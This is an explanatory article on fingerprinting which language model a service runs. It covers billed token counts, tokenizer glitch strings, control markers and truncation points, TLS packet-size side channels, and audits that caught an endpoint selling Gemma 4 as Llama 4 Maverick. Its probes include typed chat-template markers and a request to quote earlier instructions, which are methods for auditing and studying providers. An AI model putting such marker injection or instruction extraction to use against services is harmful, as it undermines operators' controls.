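# How Token Counts, Tokenizer Traces and Timing Reveal Which Language Model Is Answering

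## How a language model service sends its answers and what can be observed

A language model service runs a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, on its own computers and sells access to it over the internet. Customers send messages and receive text but never receive the model itself, so they have to rely on the name the service gives, which can be missing or false. Language model identification is the attempt to work out by other means which model is answering. Some methods compare the content of the answers with that of known models' answers. Others use by-products of the service: the number of text units it bills for, the places where its software splits words, the sizes of the encrypted packets that carry the answer, and the intervals between those packets. Security researchers call such a by-product a side channel because it reveals information through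 sizes, counts or timing rather than through content.

### Who wants to know

Buyers have the most obvious motive for checking which model is answering. Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models, and any company with suitable hardware can then sell access to them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to such companies, offers many of these models from several providers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that prices there differ up to thirtyfold for a single model. With that much money at stake, a provider may be tempted to run something cheaper than the model it advertises. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual forms of substitution: a quantized copy, whose parameters the provider has rounded to save memory; a distilled substitute, which is a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one; or a wrapper that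 passes the request to some other open model without telling the buyer.

Parikh sent 96 one-word questions, four times each, to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter (an endpoint is one address where one provider serves one named model). The answers matched the advertised model at 92 of them. One endpoint that advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4, as shown by answers that named Gemma 4 and bills that matched its token counts. Earlier audits, cited by Wang and colleagues, found problems at a larger share of endpoints. Gao and colleagues (2025) flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported identity failures at 45.8% of the reseller endpoints they checked, including one case where the much smaller GLM-4-9B was served in place of OpenAI's GPT-5.

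These figures measure different things. Gao's test checks whether an endpoint's answers follow the same statistical distribution as those of a trusted copy, and an honest provider can fail it by adding a hidden instruction to every request. When Wang and colleagues added such instructions to unaltered models, the test wrongly rejected 67% of them. The 11 endpoints out of 31 that Gao's test flagged may therefore not all be substitutions. Parikh's method only identifies which of 94 known models an endpoint most resembles.

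Some models are released without naming their developer. On 20 August 2026 a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, free of charge, from a provider that had "chosen to remain anonymous". Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, counts 20 such "stealth" releases from nine vendors in 2025 and 2026. A company that wants to build on one needs to know whose data-retention terms apply and whose infrastructure it will depend on. Asking the model is little use, as Xi reports about 300 attempts by users to make anonymous models identify themselves, with no credible result. Six days after Ox Alpha appeared, its makers revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

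Unlike buyers, a company that builds its product on another firm's model may not want the supplier identified, and the signals buyers find useful can reveal it. The software firm Writer presents its model Palmyra X5 as in-house work and has not disclosed which earlier model, if any, it started from. Parikh found that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match among the models on his panel. As he notes, this shows that the two answer alike but does not prove that one descends from the other.

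### One request from start to finish

A chat model only continues a sequence of text, so when a customer sends a service the single word "Hello", the service first wraps it in a chat template, which adds markers that show who is speaking and often some standard text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly published models, shows one short conversation prepared for two models fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B. The template for Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses each user message between an opening and a closing instruction marker. The template for Zephyr-7B puts a marker naming the speaker before every message and an end marker after it. Many templates also finish with a marker that opens the model's turn, because without it a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

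Next the service uses a program called a tokenizer to split the wrapped text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. Each token is often a word or part of one. The developer fixes the tokenizer before training the model. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du et al., 2025) describes the standard way to build one. The developer starts with a vocabulary of single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The vocabulary therefore depends on the text the developer used and on when the merging stopped. Meta, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and DeepSeek have all published tokenizers, largely so that customers can check their bills. An outsider can thus count the tokens in any text under each of those tokenizers without contacting a service.

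Tokenizers with different vocabularies split the same text differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares several tokenizers on the sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." One token for each of its twelve words and two punctuation marks would make 14. Llama 3's tokenizer produces 15, which is consistent with one word being split in two, most likely "hedgehog", the only uncommon one. The tokenizer of the first two Llama generations produces 18. The three-token difference between the Llama tokenizers is small but repeatable, and it grows with longer or more unusual text. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" is five tokens for Google's Gemini and nine for the early Llama models.

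The model processes the whole prompt before generating the answer one token at a time. Prompt caching can shorten the processing stage when an earlier prompt began with the same text. At each step of generation, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the service picks one and adds it to the text the model uses to compute the next. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 steps, or fewer if the service uses speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. Other customers' requests also affect the speed, because request batching runs many requests on the same hardware at once.

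Most services stream an answer, sending each piece while the model is still writing. Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, the company's current documentation for the Claude models, describes the order of events. The first event gives the model's name and the number of input tokens. A series of small events follows, each containing a bit of text within the same set of field names. Near the end, one event gives the reason for stopping and the number of output tokens, and a final event closes the message. In the documentation's example, the reply to "Hello" is "Hello!", which arrives in two events, one for the word and one for the exclamation mark. An event can also group several tokens, as in another example on the page, where one event holds the phrase "the current weather in New York City for you".

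The one-word message in that first example used 25 input tokens. Most of the extra tokens are material that the customer did not type, and their number varies widely between services. Parikh sent "What is today's date?" to a range of models and paid for 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on xAI's Grok 4.7.

### What encryption leaves visible

Everything above travels over an encrypted connection, almost always under the protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects ordinary web pages. The sender cuts its data into records and encrypts each one, and nobody without the key can read the contents. The length is another matter. In the current standard, the IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical rules of the internet, the length of an encrypted record is

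length = content + padding + 1 byte for the record type + the cipher's own expansion.

The expansion is 16 bytes for the ciphers in common use. Padding, which is meaningless filler that disguises the true length, is optional, and a sender that does nothing special adds none. What remains is the relation that McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

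with C a constant.

In the "Hello!" example, the two text events have identical frames, so the one containing "Hello" is exactly four bytes longer than the one containing "!", both before and after encryption. Somebody who records the traffic cannot read either event but can measure the difference and note when each one passed. This does not depend on a flaw in the cipher. According to the security appendix of the TLS standard, the protocol is open to analysis of packet lengths and timing, has no specific defence beyond optional padding, and would probably become slower and add traffic if robust defences were used.

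### Who can see what

The best-placed observer is the API caller, who sends requests directly to the service's programming interface. The caller chooses the prompt, can repeat it many times, can read and time each piece of plain text as it arrives, and gets the usage record. The reply also includes a model name, but the service fills in that string, so it deserves some distrust. So does the usage record, which can be absent or altered. In one round of tests in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026), 2,160 requests through OpenRouter produced 157 successful replies with no input count. A gateway between the caller and the model could also rewrite the counts.

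A network observer sits somewhere along the connection, for instance at an internet provider or on the same café Wi-Fi, and records another person's encrypted packets without interfering with them. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assume that the observer has only the time, size and direction of each packet. From these the observer can compute other quantities, such as bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Pouryousef and colleagues also assume that the observer doesn't have the internet addresses. A real observer normally would, and an address often reveals which company is at the other end, though seldom which of its models is answering. If the customer uses a reseller, an observer near the customer sees only the reseller's traffic with the customer, not its traffic with its supplier.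 Much of the research on this kind of observer, including McDonald and Bar Or's, is about identifying the topics people discuss with a model. Success at that is not evidence that an observer can tell which model is replying.

Someone using a finished product, such as a shopping assistant on a website, sees much less than an API caller. They see the text and perhaps get a sense of its pace, but they usually get no usage record. The product's developer has also put instructions in front of whatever the user types, and these instructions change the answers without changing the model. The user could record the packets reaching their own device, but those come from the product's server, which may have regrouped or delayed the model's output.

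An AI agent, a program built around a language model that carries out tasks in steps, can observe the least when it receives only completed messages from another agent. The other agent may well have received the answer as a stream, but Anthropic's software, for example, can collect the whole stream and return just the finished message. If the other agent then forwards only the text, the receiver has no pieces to time and no counts to compare, only the wording and perhaps the total delay. Even the wording may be limited. Wang and colleagues point out that when a model calls a tool, some configurations of current serving software return only the structured action, such as the tool's name and inputs, and drop the surrounding text.

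### Tokenizer, family, model, serving stack

A match between an unknown service and a known one may show only that they use the same tokenizer. That is useful, but many models share a tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues found a single one behind GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, OpenAI's open models and its "o" series of reasoning models, and a single one behind Claude 3 through 4.5. A token count also includes the chat template and any hidden instructions, so Chen prefers to say that matching counts point to a shared "tokenization stack", meaning the tokenizer together with these additions.

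A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name in various sizes and versions. Families do not correspond neatly to tokenizers. For example, Llama 3 and Llama 4 belong to one family but split the fox sentence into 15 and 16 tokens respectively. Models that share a name may also be built from different base models. The Hermes models in Wang and colleagues' tests share a name and a training recipe, but their developers started from two different Llama models and a Mistral model. In its choice of tools, each resembled its own base more than the other Hermes models.

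The exact model, meaning the particular version and size, is normally what a buyer has paid for. Identifying it often takes evidence other than the tokenizer. In the Ox Alpha case, tokenizer evidence could not separate GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3 because the two share a tokenizer. Xi settled on the 5.3 line from the service's declared configuration, such as the maximum length of text it accepts, but did not commit to the Flash variant before Zhipu's announcement.

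Answers also depend on the serving stack, which is the hardware, software and settings a provider uses to run a model. Two endpoints can hold the same weights but differ in numerical precision, speed, added instructions, or whether the model reasons at length before it answers. Parikh's audit flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints as different from other providers of the same model, but judging by the one-word answers, 18 of those 22 were serving the model they claimed. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, reasoned on practically every call at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on 38% of calls at one, and never at the other three. A buyer at one of those three may be getting exactly the advertised weights and still receive noticeably different answers.

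## Traces of the tokenizer in a model's text

Even if a caller distrusts both the model name and the usage record, the answers can show which tokenizer the model uses, because the model's handling of certain strings depends on how its tokenizer splits them. These strings differ between developers because of how each developer builds its vocabulary.

### How a vocabulary reflects the text behind it

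Nearly all current models use byte-pair encoding, which Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Data Mixture Inference*. A program first splits the training text into words, and no merge may cross a split, so "it is" cannot become one token however common the phrase is. The program then breaks each word into bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbours into one token. This produces an ordered list of merges, which the tokenizer applies to new text in the same order.

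That order depends on what the developer fed in. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. Prose seldom ends a line with a semicolon and code does so constantly, so the training text must have contained a lot of code. Hayase and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. Suppose the text mixed several categories, such as English, Chinese and Python, in unknown proportions α1, α2 and so on. They take a sample of each category, apply the first 51 merges to it, and count how often each pair now occurs. Because the 52nd merge won its round, the true proportions should satisfy

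α1·c1(winner) + α2·c2(winner) + … ≥ α1·c1(p) + α2·c2(p) + …

for every other pair p, where c1 is the count in the first sample, c2 the count in the second, and so on. Each merge in the list adds more conditions of this kind, and an optimisation program finds the proportions that violate them least.

Hayase and colleagues estimated the mix of text used to train a tokenizer from the tokenizer itself. They first tested the method on tokenizers that they had trained on known mixtures, and their errors were 100 to 100,000 times smaller than those of simpler methods. For published tokenizers, they estimated that the training text was 99% English for GPT-2, 63% code for GPT-3.5 and 39% non-English for GPT-4o. Two developers who gather their text independently are therefore very unlikely to end up with the same token list.

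The rarest vocabulary entries are the most distinctive, since a single document can create one. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several odd entries in the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a coding model, to the tokenizer's published training text. One long run of mock Latin came from a single document about variable names in Java, and some Swiss German words came from a file of solutions to a word game. According to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*, the Chinese part of GPT-4o's vocabulary is full of pornography and gambling phrases from spam websites.

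### Strings that a model cannot repeat

Developers often build a tokenizer on different text than they use to train the model. Some entries in the vocabulary then hardly occur in training, and the model never learns what they stand for. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made the problem famous in 2023 with " SolidGoldMagikarp", an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. Later that year the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described a similar case in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. GPT-4 produced "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when told to repeat " davidjl", with the space in front. The entry probably came from the name of a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times to a forum devoted to counting.

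People found these "glitch tokens" largely by hand until Land and Bartolo automated the search. Their method uses the model's embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks these numbers at every training step, but when a token occurs in the training text, its row is also updated in ways that counteract the shrinkage. A row close to zero therefore probably belongs to a token that was rare in training. This test fails for models that use the same table for input and output, because every training step then adjusts all the rows. For those models, Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and look for other rows that point in nearly the same direction.

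The next step is to prompt the model to repeat each entry in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. An entry counts as undertrained if the model gives it a probability below 1%. This test typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the whole vocabulary as undertrained. The method also held up on OLMo, a model whose training text is public, where the size of a row closely followed how often its token occurred in training.

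An API caller can't inspect a closed model's weights but can test it with strings that fail on open models. Land and Bartolo asked Mistral's "medium" model, whose weights were unpublished, to repeat strings on which Meta's Llama 2 models typically fail, and it failed too. A leaked early version had already suggested that the model derived from Llama 2. Mistral's "large" model failed instead on strings typical of the company's own smaller models.

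For Claude, they started from the tokenizer Anthropic had published for Claude 2 and looked for long entries contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" in "iCandidateFaciNum". The shorter entry is a by-product of the merges that built the longer one and seldom occurs alone. Some of these fragments confused Claude 2.1, but none confused Claude 3, which is consistent with a note in Anthropic's software that the old tokenizer is not accurate for the newer models.

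Later models have the same weakness. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison links to an exploration of two Chinese models that treated " Nameeee" sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. *Problematic Tokens* (2024) reports that GPT-4o has trouble with long Chinese tokens and that GPT-4, which uses a different tokenizer, has less. Callers may also be able to find such strings for OpenAI's later closed models without guessing, because GPT-5 shares its tokenizer with OpenAI's open models, whose embeddings anyone can search.

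The test is useful only if the string is exact, because some entries begin with a tab or a dollar sign, and an extra space in front of them changes how the tokenizer splits the string. A failure is better evidence than a success, because a model that repeats the string correctly may have the same vocabulary but have had more examples of the string in its training data. For example, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is undertrained in both, but Land and Bartolo did not confirm it in GPT-2 itself. Similarly, GPT-NeoX and OLMo use essentially the same tokenizer, but of the 993 entries tested in each, 10 were confirmed in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. A long enough list of failures might therefore distinguish models that share a tokenizer, though Land and Bartolo did not test this.

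### Control markers typed as text

The markers in a chat template are also vocabulary entries, but developers add them by hand, so they are not learned from text. A user can type the same characters into a message. The service can either treat them as ordinary text and split them into several tokens, or convert them into the single control token they spell. According to documentation from the hosting company Together AI, production tokenizers normally treat them as ordinary text unless the operator asks for conversion.

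If a service does convert the marker, the model's text can show it. In 2023 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini found that GPT-4 ignored the end-of-text marker in a user's message. When the model wrote the marker itself, the system ended the document and began a new one. So if a caller asks the model to repeat a sentence containing the marker, and only the marker is missing from the copy, the tokenizer probably has an entry for that marker. A model from another family would more likely copy it letter by letter.

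Markers can also appear in a model's output. While Land and Bartolo were testing Mistral's "large" model, it occasionally answered with a tool-call marker and a numbered reserve marker. Mistral's open 8x22B model later turned out to have both in its tokenizer.

A single marker seldom identifies a model, because several developers use the same ones. The blogger davedean (2026) compared several tokenizers in *Identifying Pony Alpha* and found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-4 both encode the end-of-text marker as a single token. A pair of markers that opens a GLM prompt is stronger evidence, because it takes two tokens in GLM-4's tokenizer and six or eight in the others. If a model copies a marker intact, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't belong to a family that uses the marker, since the provider's software may have neutralised the marker before the model read it.

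### Where an answer breaks off

A caller can usually limit an answer to a set number of tokens, and the service stops the model at that limit, even in the middle of a word. The last visible character then marks a token boundary. In davedean's comparison, Qwen2.5's tokenizer turned a fifteen-digit number into 15 tokens, so each digit is a token. Llama 3's and DeepSeek-V3's tokenizers produced five, which suggests groups of three digits. If a caller asks a model to repeat a number that begins with 123 and allows one token, a model with Qwen2.5's tokenizer should return "1" and one with Llama 3's should return "123". Raising the limit one token at a time reveals each later boundary.

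Token counts for several words identify a tokenizer better than the count for one. Roberts and colleagues count five tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism" with Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok, so a caller can't tell them apart from that word alone. The Hawaiian name of the reef triggerfish, humuhumunukunukuapua'a, takes 11 tokens with Gemini, 10 with DeepSeek-V3 and 9 with Grok. The early Llama tokenizer and that of Google's older T5 model give the same count as each other for both words, so a caller would have to compare where they split the words or try more text.

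The answer does not always begin with the requested word, because a model may open with a polite phrase. A model that reasons before answering can use up the token limit on text the caller never sees. Some tokens contain only part of a character, which is common with emoji and rarer scripts, so cutting the output after one can leave an unreadable symbol or nothing.

Streaming can reveal token boundaries in a single request. If the service sends each token as its own piece, the caller sees every boundary. Padding does not hide the boundaries from the caller, who receives the plain text. Grouping several whole tokens into a piece hides the boundaries inside it, but each break between pieces is still a token boundary, so the caller can rule out any tokenizer that would have placed a token across a break. Several tokenizers may still fit, and a service that regroups its text by characters or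 words for smoother display removes this evidence.

### Unnamed models recognised by their tokenizers

Developers have applied these ideas to anonymous models, usually using the service's token counts. Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. Two days later davedean published a comparison of 17 strings, including ordinary sentences, code, Chinese and Russian text, and control markers. He compared the number of tokens each string added to the service's count with the counts from local copies of four tokenizers. GLM-4's tokenizer matched on 16 strings, Qwen2.5's on 11, and DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's on 10 each.

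These scores overstate the strength of the test, because six of the strings had the same token count under all four tokenizers and so could not distinguish them. Pony Alpha's count matched GLM-4 alone on only two strings, the fifteen-digit number and the pair of GLM markers. It matched no tokenizer on the remaining string, a row of three emoji. Pony Alpha used seven tokens for it and GLM-4 uses nine, which davedean took as a sign that the developer had updated the tokenizer.

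He was highly confident that Pony Alpha used a tokenizer very similar to GLM-4's, and thought it very likely that the model came from Zhipu. He noted that the tokenizer could not distinguish one GLM version from another, so he based his guess that the model was the unreleased GLM-5 on reports that Zhipu was about to launch it. The guess was correct, as Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, a post on that model's release, recounts the Pony Alpha episode as the model's backstory.

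In the later case of Ox Alpha, Zhipu confirmed that it had made the model. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, published while the maker was still unknown, lists matching tokenization among the early evidence for Zhipu, along with the handling of video, nearly identical answers and the company's habit of testing models under "Alpha" names. DeepSeek was another candidate, but its tokenization did not match. The tokenizer had pointed to the right developer, and the exact model name came from Zhipu's announcement, reported in TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

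A less well documented earlier case is Quasar Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter in spring 2025. Blog posts linked it to OpenAI partly through a fault in its Chinese text. onedollarvps' *Quasar Alpha AI Model* says that earlier OpenAI models had the same fault, but gives equal weight to the format of the identifiers attached to each reply. In April, dewflowai's *Mystery Solved* (2025) reported that Quasar Alpha belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. GPT-4.1 shares GPT-4o's tokenizer, so a shared fault is plausible, though no one appears to have measured it. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes hosting a trial of an unreleased OpenAI model and warns that "every tokenization pattern is a clue".

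Many people wrongly took Hunter Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter in March 2026, for DeepSeek's next model. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports that it was an early build of MiMo-V2-Pro from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. According to AlgeriaTech News, tokenizer analysis had shown that its vocabulary differed from those of the large American developers and resembled those of Chinese models. This correctly pointed to a Chinese developer but left several possible companies. If the list of candidates omits the true developer, the closest match will always be wrong.

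### Reused, inherited and replaced tokenizers

A tokenizer identifies a developer only if no other developer uses it, and many developers share tokenizers. Land and Bartolo found that the Pythia and OLMo models use GPT-NeoX's tokenizer. They also found that three companies built on the tokenizer OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Stability AI modified it slightly for StableLM2, Alibaba extended it for Qwen, and Meta added about 28,000 entries to it for Llama 3. Hayase and colleagues found that the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list are copied from GPT-3.5's. Copied tokenizers can carry over glitch strings. " ForCanBeConverted" makes OpenAI's older models malfunction and is also undertrained in StableLM2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3, so a caller who tested only that string could not tell the four companies apart.

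Developers can avoid this mistake by testing the parts of the tokenizer that each company added. Llama 3's added entries include "krvldkf", which OpenAI's older models are unlikely to mishandle. Differences in how tokenizers split text also help. StableLM2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, unlike the OpenAI tokenizer it is based on.

Fine-tuning makes a tokenizer match harder to interpret, because a company that continues training an existing model normally keeps the tokenizer whose vocabulary the model learned with. In March 2026 the software company Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2, and users soon noticed references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). It also said that only about a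 quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into that base. Moonshot's official account, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), agreed that Kimi provided the foundation and described Cursor's use as part of an authorised partnership. In such a case, a tokenizer match can correctly identify the base model and still lead a buyer to misidentify the product.

A company can also extend the tokenizer it inherits. Rakuten, a Japanese company, added Japanese entries when it continued training a Mistral model, and Land and Bartolo found that the additions formed a separate cluster in the embeddings. To an outside observer, the old entries would point to Mistral and the new ones to Rakuten.

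A mismatch can also mislead, because developers replace tokenizers between versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and Meta did with Llama 3. Anthropic kept the same tokenizer from Claude 3 through 4.5, but as far as Willison, who maintains a tool for counting Claude's tokens, can tell, Anthropic changed it with Claude Opus 4.7. A caller who compared the text boundaries of Opus 4.7 with those of Opus 4.6 could wrongly conclude that the newer model was not Claude.

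## Token counts reported by the service

A caller can learn how a tokenizer splits text without cutting answers short, because most replies include a usage record with the number of input tokens. Providers have good reason to count tokens, since customers pay by the token. According to OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting*, every response from the marketplace includes counts made with the model's native tokenizer.

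Input token counts are better than output counts for identifying a model, because the caller controls the input but not the output. When Parikh called Grok 4.7 repeatedly, the reasoning part of the output ranged from 29 to 498 tokens, while the hidden part of the input stayed the same length.

An input count includes the chat template and any hidden instructions as well as the caller's own text. When davedean tested Pony Alpha, he subtracted one count from another to cancel out this extra text. In his hypothetical example, a service reports 2,014 tokens for "Hello" and 2,018 for "Hello elephant". Both counts include the same extra text, so the added word must account for the four additional tokens. He could then look for a tokenizer that splits "elephant" into four.

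That last step requires the candidate's tokenizer, or a service that will count tokens with it. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, notes that Anthropic's counting service, for example, accepts the name of any Claude model. Chen needs neither, and instead compares the token counts from two live endpoints.

### Comparing two endpoints

The method is to send the same list of texts to endpoints A and B and, for each text x, subtract one input count from the other:

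d(x) = cB(x) − cA(x)

Chen then finds the difference that occurs most often and computes

score = texts that show the commonest difference ÷ texts for which both endpoints returned a count.

Suppose A reports 12, 20, 31, 45 and 60 tokens for five texts, and B reports 37, 45, 56, 70 and 85. B's count is always 25 higher, so the score is 5/5 = 1. If B had reported 14, 22, 30, 52 and 62 instead, the differences would be 2, 2, −1, 7 and 2. Three of the five agree, so the score would be 0.6.

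To see why a constant difference matters, split each count into the tokens of the text itself, T(x), and the overhead H, which covers the template and anything else the service adds. Then

d(x) = [TB(x) − TA(x)] + [HB − HA].

If A and B share a tokenizer, the first bracket is zero for every text and only the difference in overhead remains. A fixed hidden prefix of any length adds the same number of tokens to every count, so the score stays at 1. If the tokenizers differ, the first bracket changes from text to text, because one tokenizer may have a single token for a Chinese phrase or a row of digits that the other splits into several.

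The difference can vary for other reasons. A template may wrap some kinds of message differently from others, the hidden text may change between calls, or one provider may count tokens in its own way. The score cannot distinguish these causes from a change of tokenizer.

A correlation between the two lists of counts would be a poor substitute for Chen's score, which weights each text equally regardless of length. Long texts take many tokens under any tokenizer, so a few of them can produce a high correlation between unrelated models.

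Even unrelated tokenizers score above zero, because they give the same counts for much ordinary text. On davedean's 17 strings, the formula gives 0.94 for Pony Alpha against GLM-4, but also 0.65 against Qwen2.5 and 0.59 against both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. A tester therefore has to set a minimum score for a match.

### A threshold that worked and then did not

Chen looked for such a threshold and tested whether it held on new models. The study used 24 pairs of OpenRouter endpoints. Half the pairs were models from the same family, such as two sizes of Gemma 4, and half were models from different families. The family labels came from the developers' public model names, so they do not prove that one model's weights descend from another's.

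The 30 texts covered English, Chinese, mixed scripts, source code, emoji, punctuation, blank space, structured data, web addresses and two long repetitive passages. Chen sent each text as a plain user message, capped the reply at one token to save money, and ran the full set three times. Testing both endpoints in each of the 24 pairs took 24 × 2 × 30 × 3 = 4,320 calls.

Chen treats a round as valid only if at least 20 texts, and at least 80% of those sent, have a count from both endpoints. Otherwise the round gets no score, rather than a score of zero. A pair of endpoints needs three valid rounds, and its final score is the average of their scores. Without these rules, a blocked request would look like evidence that two models differ.

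Of the twelve pairs used for development, all six same-family pairs scored higher than all six different-family pairs. GLM-5.3 Flash and GLM-5.2 had a perfect score in every round, as did the two Gemma 4 models and two small models in Mistral's Ministral line. The weakest same-family pair, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, averaged 0.79, and the strongest different-family pair reached 0.53. Chen's rule tests the observed scores and the midpoints between them as cut-offs. Two of these, 0.661 and 0.789, separated the groups equally well, and averaging them gave a cut-off of 0.725. The two Qwen3 models scored anywhere from 0.67 to 1 in different rounds, so a test with only one round could have misclassified them as coming from different families.

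Chen kept the other 12 pairs as a holdout set and did not use them until the rules and the threshold were final. Only six of them produced three valid rounds. Four of the six paired models from the same family, and the threshold classified two of these correctly, a pair of Qwen3.6 models and the reasoning and ordinary versions of a Qwen3 model that reads images. It misclassified Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 0.54, and dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. It classified both different-family pairs correctly.

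The DeepSeek result is more surprising because the undated endpoints of the same two models had passed in development. DeepSeek may have changed a tokenizer or template between releases, or the requests may have reached providers that wrap messages differently, but Chen could not tell which.

The sample is small, so two recognised pairs out of four give a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.85 for the true recognition rate, and two correct rejections give one of 0.34 to 1 for the rejection rate. The two misses still show that not every pair within a family will pass. Chen thinks that adding more pairs like those used in development would not have fixed the threshold, because family was the wrong target, since a developer can give one family name to models with different tokenizers or templates. A high score is strong evidence that two endpoints share a tokenizer and a way of wrapping requests,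 but a low score is weak evidence about who made them.

The study barely examines the opposite error. Most of its different-family pairs compare models from developers with separate vocabularies, such as Google and Mistral, which are easy to tell apart. A harder test would be a product built on another company's weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on a Kimi model. That pair would score 1 if both used the same tokenizer and template.

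### An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest use of token counts in an audit is Parikh's test of a Llama 4 Maverick endpoint on OpenRouter whose one-word answers had most closely matched those of Gemma 4 31B. He sent the same three messages to that endpoint, to other providers of Maverick and to providers of Gemma 4 31B, then compared the number of input tokens each one billed.

| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B | Difference | Llama 4 Maverick | Difference |
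|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is today's date?" | 20 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| A request to quote any earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 0 | 40 | 3 |
| A question about its name and maker | 24 | 24 | 0 | 21 | 3 |

For Gemma, the most common difference is 0, which occurs in all three messages, so the score is 3/3 = 1. For Maverick, the most common difference is 3, which occurs in two of the three messages, so the score is 2/3 = 0.67. That is below the 0.725 threshold, but three messages are too few to apply it. Chen's rules require at least 20 texts and would classify both results as uninformative.

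More texts make a false match less likely. In the different-family pair that scored 0.53, the two models showed the same difference on 16 of the 30 texts. Three texts drawn at random would all come from those 16 about one time in seven, giving a perfect score to two unrelated models. Tokenizers also tend to agree on short English questions.

The match with Gemma is stronger than its score of 1 indicates, however, because the token totals, which include the template, are identical. Chen's formula would also give 1 if the endpoint had always reported seven more tokens than Gemma.

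A tester could also have easily misread the figures for Maverick. In the original audit, which used only short questions of one pattern, the endpoint reported three more tokens than its peers, as it would if the provider were running genuine Maverick weights and adding a tiny prefix to each prompt. Four days later Parikh measured a surplus of 3 on one of those questions, 4 when he added a system prompt (an instruction that a caller places ahead of the conversation), and 3 on a longer message. With the three messages in the table, the differences are 3, 4, 3, 5, 3 and 3. A fixed prefix can't produce that series, but two tokenizers that split most short English alike can.

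Parikh also asked the endpoint for its name and maker. In two of three attempts it answered that it was Gemma 4 from Google DeepMind, and all three of its replies about its instructions mentioned training by Google. Two other Maverick endpoints named Llama and Meta every time. A model's statements about its origins are unreliable on their own, as many failed attempts to question anonymous models show, but here the control endpoints gave the expected answer and the suspect endpoint's answer matched its billing. Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidates based on the one-word answers.

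The endpoint charged $0.85 per million output tokens, between the $0.65 and $1.00 charged by the two Maverick endpoints that passed, so its price did not distinguish it from them. Customers could also reach it without choosing it. When Parikh made ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick without naming a provider, four returned this endpoint's token counts.

On 14 October 2026 he sent the finding to the provider and to OpenRouter. The provider replied that the endpoint was serving Meta's official release of Llama 4 Maverick in 8-bit precision, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found his requests in its records and reproduced the counts the next day. By 20 October the endpoint was gone from the marketplace. Neither company has explained why the endpoint returned Gemma's answers and token counts, so it is still unclear whether the provider substituted the model on purpose or misrouted its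 traffic.

### Text that the caller did not send

A token count that exceeds the expected figure by a fixed amount points to added text. Parikh searched for such surpluses on OpenRouter, as did Wang and colleagues, who defined the expected figure differently.

Parikh compared each endpoint's input token count with the most common count among other providers of the same model. Of the 95 endpoints with such peers, 19 charged for more input than their peers. Fifteen of the 19 answered like the model they advertised, including three Llama 3.3 70B endpoints with 25 extra tokens, so a higher count does not prove substitution. But all four endpoints that failed the one-word test were among the 19.

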